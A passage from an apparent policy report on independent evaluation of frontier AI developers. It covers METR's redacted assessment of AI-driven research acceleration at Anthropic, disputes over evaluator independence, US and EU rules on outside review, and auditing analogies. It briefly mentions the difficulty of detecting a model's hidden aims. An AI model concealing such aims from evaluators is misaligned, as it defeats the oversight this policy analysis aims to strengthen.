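METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic therefore couldn't stop METR from announcing an unwelcome conclusion, but it could redact most of the evidence supporting that conclusion.

A company can also stop part of a review before it produces anything to publish. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has no independent figure for this split, which matters a great deal when a company promises to put more effort into safety. Because METR reported the change, readers at least know not to treat the missing result as a good one. Comparing a review's original plan with the topics in its final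 report can reveal such gaps.

### What would have counted against Anthropic

A review provides little reassurance if every likely result would have suited the developer. This review could have gone badly for Anthropic. The company had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and a doubling of overall progress because of AI would bring it to its policy's threshold for automated research. An estimated speedup factor close to 1 would have supported Anthropic's position, while one well above 2 would have undermined it.

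METR's estimate of about 2 does neither clearly. It compares Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, as the threshold does, but the threshold requires progress to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period. If the fastest earlier rate was 25% above that baseline, METR's 2 would become 1.6.

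Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Either position is reasonable given the evidence, because a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 extends well to both sides of 2.

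Anthropic may also have had a reason to publicize the result, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an admission against the company's interests. Anthropic was planning what could be the largest share offering in history later that month, and news of faster progress may please investors even if it worries regulators.

### How long the finding stays valid

The main assessment describes Anthropic in October 2026, but the companion review covers models from 15 July, 113 days before METR published the review. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in 226, or more than seven months. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk should not reassure anyone about the models Anthropic had by November.

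The measurement method may not stay useful for long either, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If nobody adds harder tests, the index could show a slowdown while research is still accelerating. Repeating the assessment would require new tasks as well as new data.

### What a reader can still conclude

The public evidence indicates that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate is 1.1 times the old rate, although a 10% increase would matter far less than a doubling. The evidence does not establish that AI caused most of the change. METR thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

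Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement gives the conclusions some support because Anthropic knows what the redacted evidence contains and could have disputed METR's reading of it. But both organisations worked from the same data, so an error in the data could have misled both.

Some of the more dramatic claims about the assessment depend on further assumptions. In informal polls on Slack, where staff voted with emoji, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence. Cotra offers a way to reconcile it with a mere doubling of overall progress. Models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing power, so she estimates that algorithmic progress must have accelerated by 2 to 3 times. Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and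 computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each:

progress = √(labour × computing power)

Cotra estimates that making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra computing power would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because later discoveries are harder to make.

The argument shows that the staff's estimate isn't absurd, but it adds little independent support. The formula squares the acceleration in algorithmic progress, which magnifies any error in that figure. If progress had accelerated by only 1.3 times, the same formula would give a labour speed-up of 1.7 times. The result also depends on the untested assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

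People who put little trust in METR's judgement can still use the benchmark results, which are consistent with any figure from 1.1 to 2.9 times. To accept METR's conclusion that the figure is about 2 and that AI is the main cause, they have to rely on METR's reading of evidence they can't see. METR's independence therefore matters more here than it would if the evidence were public.

### The dispute over independence

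Critics can make a strong case without accusing anyone at METR of dishonesty, starting with companies' control over access. A company that dislikes an evaluator's work can invite someone else next time instead of censoring it. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Companies can turn away governments too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

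The next concern is money. Gyges argues that free tokens are a form of payment because they are the main product AI companies sell. He also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's most recent funding included $10 million from a programme at RAND, which had received money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it.

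Critics also point to personal ties. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some evaluators also have links to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI risk. People who share friends, donors and career prospects with a company's staff may give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing. A shared outlook could also make evaluators too ready to believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast.

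Evaluators have a strong case too. METR refuses payment from the companies it reviews. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million. If the RAND grant is part of that total, it makes up about 14%. With this much support, METR could survive losing one company's cooperation. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its future doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

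METR also has a practical reason to accept tokens. If it had to buy them to test a company's model, it would be passing its donors' money to that company. This defence is less convincing for the tokens METR says it also uses for research and engineering. METR could remove much of the doubt by paying for those uses and publishing the value of the tokens it receives for evaluations.

As for personal ties, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judging models. They know where a company's records are likely to be incomplete. METR's spokesperson added that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation ended. That rebuts the simplest charge, that he was on the board during the investigation, but it doesn't remove every reason for concern.

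The best reason to trust METR's reviews is the criticism it has published. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's previous argument about automated research and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. The November assessment went further, casting doubt on a public statement Anthropic had made three months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were confirming what they already believed.

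Both of METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about automated research cast doubt on part of the company's case but agreed that the risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would reach that verdict if the risk really was low, but an evaluator that was too lenient about the most important conclusions might reach it too, so these reviews can't settle the dispute.

The critics are right that METR lacks the independence of a bank supervisor, but they have not shown that its ties changed a finding. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. Such a review would be a cheap way to replace some of the argument with facts, but Anthropic could still end METR's access.

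### Why good access may still yield weak evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator could spend months inside a company without learning what it needs to know. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access AI companies have promised produces useful results. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reported that many questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. When Anthropic opened its offices to METR, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

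METR's assessment supports this objection. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. If Anthropic lifted every redaction, readers could check METR's reasoning but might still not know whether the right figure was 1.3 or 3. Even people inside the company, who have the fullest access, disagree about how much AI has helped them.

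Part of the difficulty is that nobody has a good unit for measuring research progress. Benchmark scores don't measure how well researchers choose what to study. Staff surveys measure how productive people feel, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This is a real change, but a team may learn no more from ten quick experiments than from one well-chosen experiment.

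The objection doesn't justify keeping evaluators out. Without access, METR would have had no data on unreleased models and would not have known about the 1.97 figure. Access made it fairly easy to expose a misleading statement because the company's own records contained the relevant figures. It helped much less in explaining why progress had accelerated, because no existing record could establish the cause.

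Evaluators could get stronger evidence by using their access to run experiments. Anthropic could let METR randomly assign comparable research tasks to staff with and without the newest internal model. Graders who didn't know which staff had the model would then judge the results. This would show how much the model speeds up each task without relying on anyone's impressions. The method would work only for tasks short enough to repeat many times, and Anthropic would have to take its best model away from some researchers during the experiment.

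## Legal duties and the supervision of evaluators

Almost every outside review so far has depended on a developer's invitation. The White House Accord is voluntary, and no US law now in force requires frontier developers to let outsiders test their models. The European Union comes closer to requiring this. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, and a bill before Congress would go further.

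### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

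The Code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the signatory searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified, so the duty is weaker where qualified evaluators are scarce. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

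Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that ignored the Code's commitment on outside evaluators wouldn't automatically owe one, but it would lose its simplest way to prove compliance.

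On outside evaluation, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, only requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes the same approach.

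Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require developers there to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

| Rule | Outside review | Who enforces it | Start |
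|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | The Commission's AI Office, through the AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure only | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Disclosure only | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
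| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. A company can easily comply with a policy if it interprets the key terms itself.

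### The bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the stricter of the two federal proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the developer's size.

A large developer is one that, over the past three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

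The bill adds a second kind of review for very large developers, defined as those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. These developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The verifiers would report at least every six months, cover internal use of models as well as public releases, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer that refused them necessary access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

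The bill would give verifiers a legal right to the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic only by invitation. The Commerce Department could also read the full report and reject excessive redactions. The public might still see little, because developers could redact trade secrets.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, takes a lighter approach. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its main terms.

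| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | For very large developers, organisations the Commerce Department has licensed | Anyone who registers with the department and certifies themselves |
| Standards | The department sets minimum requirements and can update them | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, if payment doesn't depend on the results |
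| If an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It tells the department within 72 hours, and the department can suspend the model | It tells the department within 72 hours, and the department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI wrote on social media that without licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim, who quotes him, adds that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model might cause, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

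One argument for requiring a court order is that the government suspended Fable 5 in June on evidence that outsiders couldn't examine. But the FRONTIER Act also has protections against arbitrary orders. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could get a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. If a court had to hear the whole case first, it might not rule in time to address an imminent danger.

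Neither proposal had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

Anthropic's text remains a draft, shared with a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws. Dario Amodei went further in a post on 7 December, conceding that this wording was too broad and that the company shouldn't have presented the document as what looked like a complete bill. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces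 his post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he had not read the draft. If Anthropic keeps to this position, it will be asking for more than its draft did and, on state laws, for more than the FRONTIER Act does.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so an auditor that upsets a client can lose that client's business. In 2000, for example, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

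Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Clients still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts, must hire and oversee them. Audit firms can't sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must rotate off after five years. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund the board through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its standards.

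The board's inspectors read the auditors' working papers. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. Even so, auditors with decades of experience and a powerful supervisor often do inadequate work, and outsiders would not know this without the inspections.

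Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The main obstacle is that AI evaluators' findings are harder to check than those of financial auditors, who can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules. An inspector could check whether AI evaluators recorded their methods and disclosed their conflicts of interest, but would have a much harder time showing that they were wrong about a model's hidden aims.

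### Inspectors who work for the regulator

Nuclear plant owners in the United States fund most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, but they can't choose its inspectors or send them away. A company needs a government licence before it can operate a reactor, and the commission stations resident inspectors at the plants. These inspectors can go almost anywhere on site without notice. The commission moves them after a few years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

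This is close to what critics of METR's position say is missing, though it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find the most serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the damage took to develop.

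### Ways to supervise AI evaluators

Accreditation is the quickest option to set up. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. A certificate would help a developer or regulator tell a capable biosecurity team from a firm that had only added AI to its list of services. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations, which can improve their methods and would lose their licences if their work fails. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods will change.

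But an entry test can keep out good evaluators. The bill would license only applicants that demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and many skilled evaluators have worked at AI companies or have close friends there. If the regulator interpreted independence strictly, it could exclude much of the field, but under a loose interpretation the licence would provide little reassurance about conflicts of interest.

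Regular inspections would check how evaluators work after they get a licence. An inspector could repeat part of a review, or check whether an evaluator had dropped a line of inquiry after the developer objected. Inspection matters more for AI than for accounting because AI companies redact so much of the evidence. However, the inspecting body would need access to the same secrets as the evaluators, and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

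The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on the threat of revoking verifiers' licences. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. The bill would also make them immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Immunity could persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes a pressure that financial auditors face.

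A payment pool, in which developers pay into a common fund and an independent body chooses the evaluator, would deal with the client's influence more directly. The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

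Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool alone, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor, and checking the auditor's work, can change what the auditor reports.

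The cost of a pool shouldn't be an obstacle. Even a $5 million contribution would be about 0.15% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year spent on AI by a developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold. Deciding who would run the pool is harder. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the body assigning them would have great power over which groups survived, and random assignment could send a cybersecurity team to review a biology claim.

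An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to demand an accurate, thorough review and to charge more if the results are poor. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit AI cover from developers that sell to the state. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. The worst ones could also cost more than any insurer could pay, so the insurer's losses would be far smaller than society's.

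Governments can also use their buying power to press for independent review. A health or defence department could refuse to buy a model that has not had a recent one, perhaps without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry. But a developer could decline the contract, and a review of the product on sale might not cover models the company used only internally.

When the government tests AI systems directly, developers neither choose nor pay the tester, and the tester can use classified information. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares this option with private verifiers. Sexton notes that CAISI has a budget of only $15 million and argues that it needs at least $100 million a year. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*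 (2026).

Sexton also warns that agencies can be slow and that a White House could use control over releases for political ends. He thinks private verifiers might reduce that danger, but could end up approving models without real scrutiny because developers pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, political officials would still make the final decision to suspend a model.

### When review becomes a formality

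Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". This is most likely when reviewers check only whether a company has kept its promises, because the company can choose to promise little. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by having the largest developers' verifiers judge whether protections are adequate. It defines protections as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

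That test is hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk with any confidence, so a verifier could justify either answer, and a developer choosing its own verifier would have reason to prefer an optimistic one. Assigning verifiers at random would reduce that problem, and the Commerce Department's minimum requirements could give them a firmer standard to apply.

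Reviews could also come too late to affect a model's release. Sexton notes that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months apart, so a verifier reporting every six months might assess both after people were already using them. Verifiers could choose to report more often, and the government could order extra assessments, but a rule tying assessments to major releases would be more reliable.

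### The shortage of evaluators

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took nearly 28 person-weeks and covered one area of risk. If five developers each needed two such reviews a year in four areas, the 40 reviews would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or a full year's work for 24 people. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but these reviewers would need rare expertise, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Thorough reviews of whole companies would require many more reviewers.

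Mandatory review would attract money and people to the field, but not immediately. If a law created demand faster than the field could train reviewers, developers would hire whoever was available, and a poor review from a licensed organisation could be more misleading than no review. The FRONTIER Act lets licensed organisations subcontract specialised work, which would allow small expert groups to contribute without reviewing a whole company.

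The bill also delays the duty to hire a verifier until one is available. Very large developers would have up to a year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for new work. This avoids forcing companies to use unqualified verifiers, but the requirement would never begin if no suitable organisation obtained a licence. Congress could instead set a fixed start date and have CAISI review any developer that couldn't find a verifier, provided it also gave CAISI the staff to do so.
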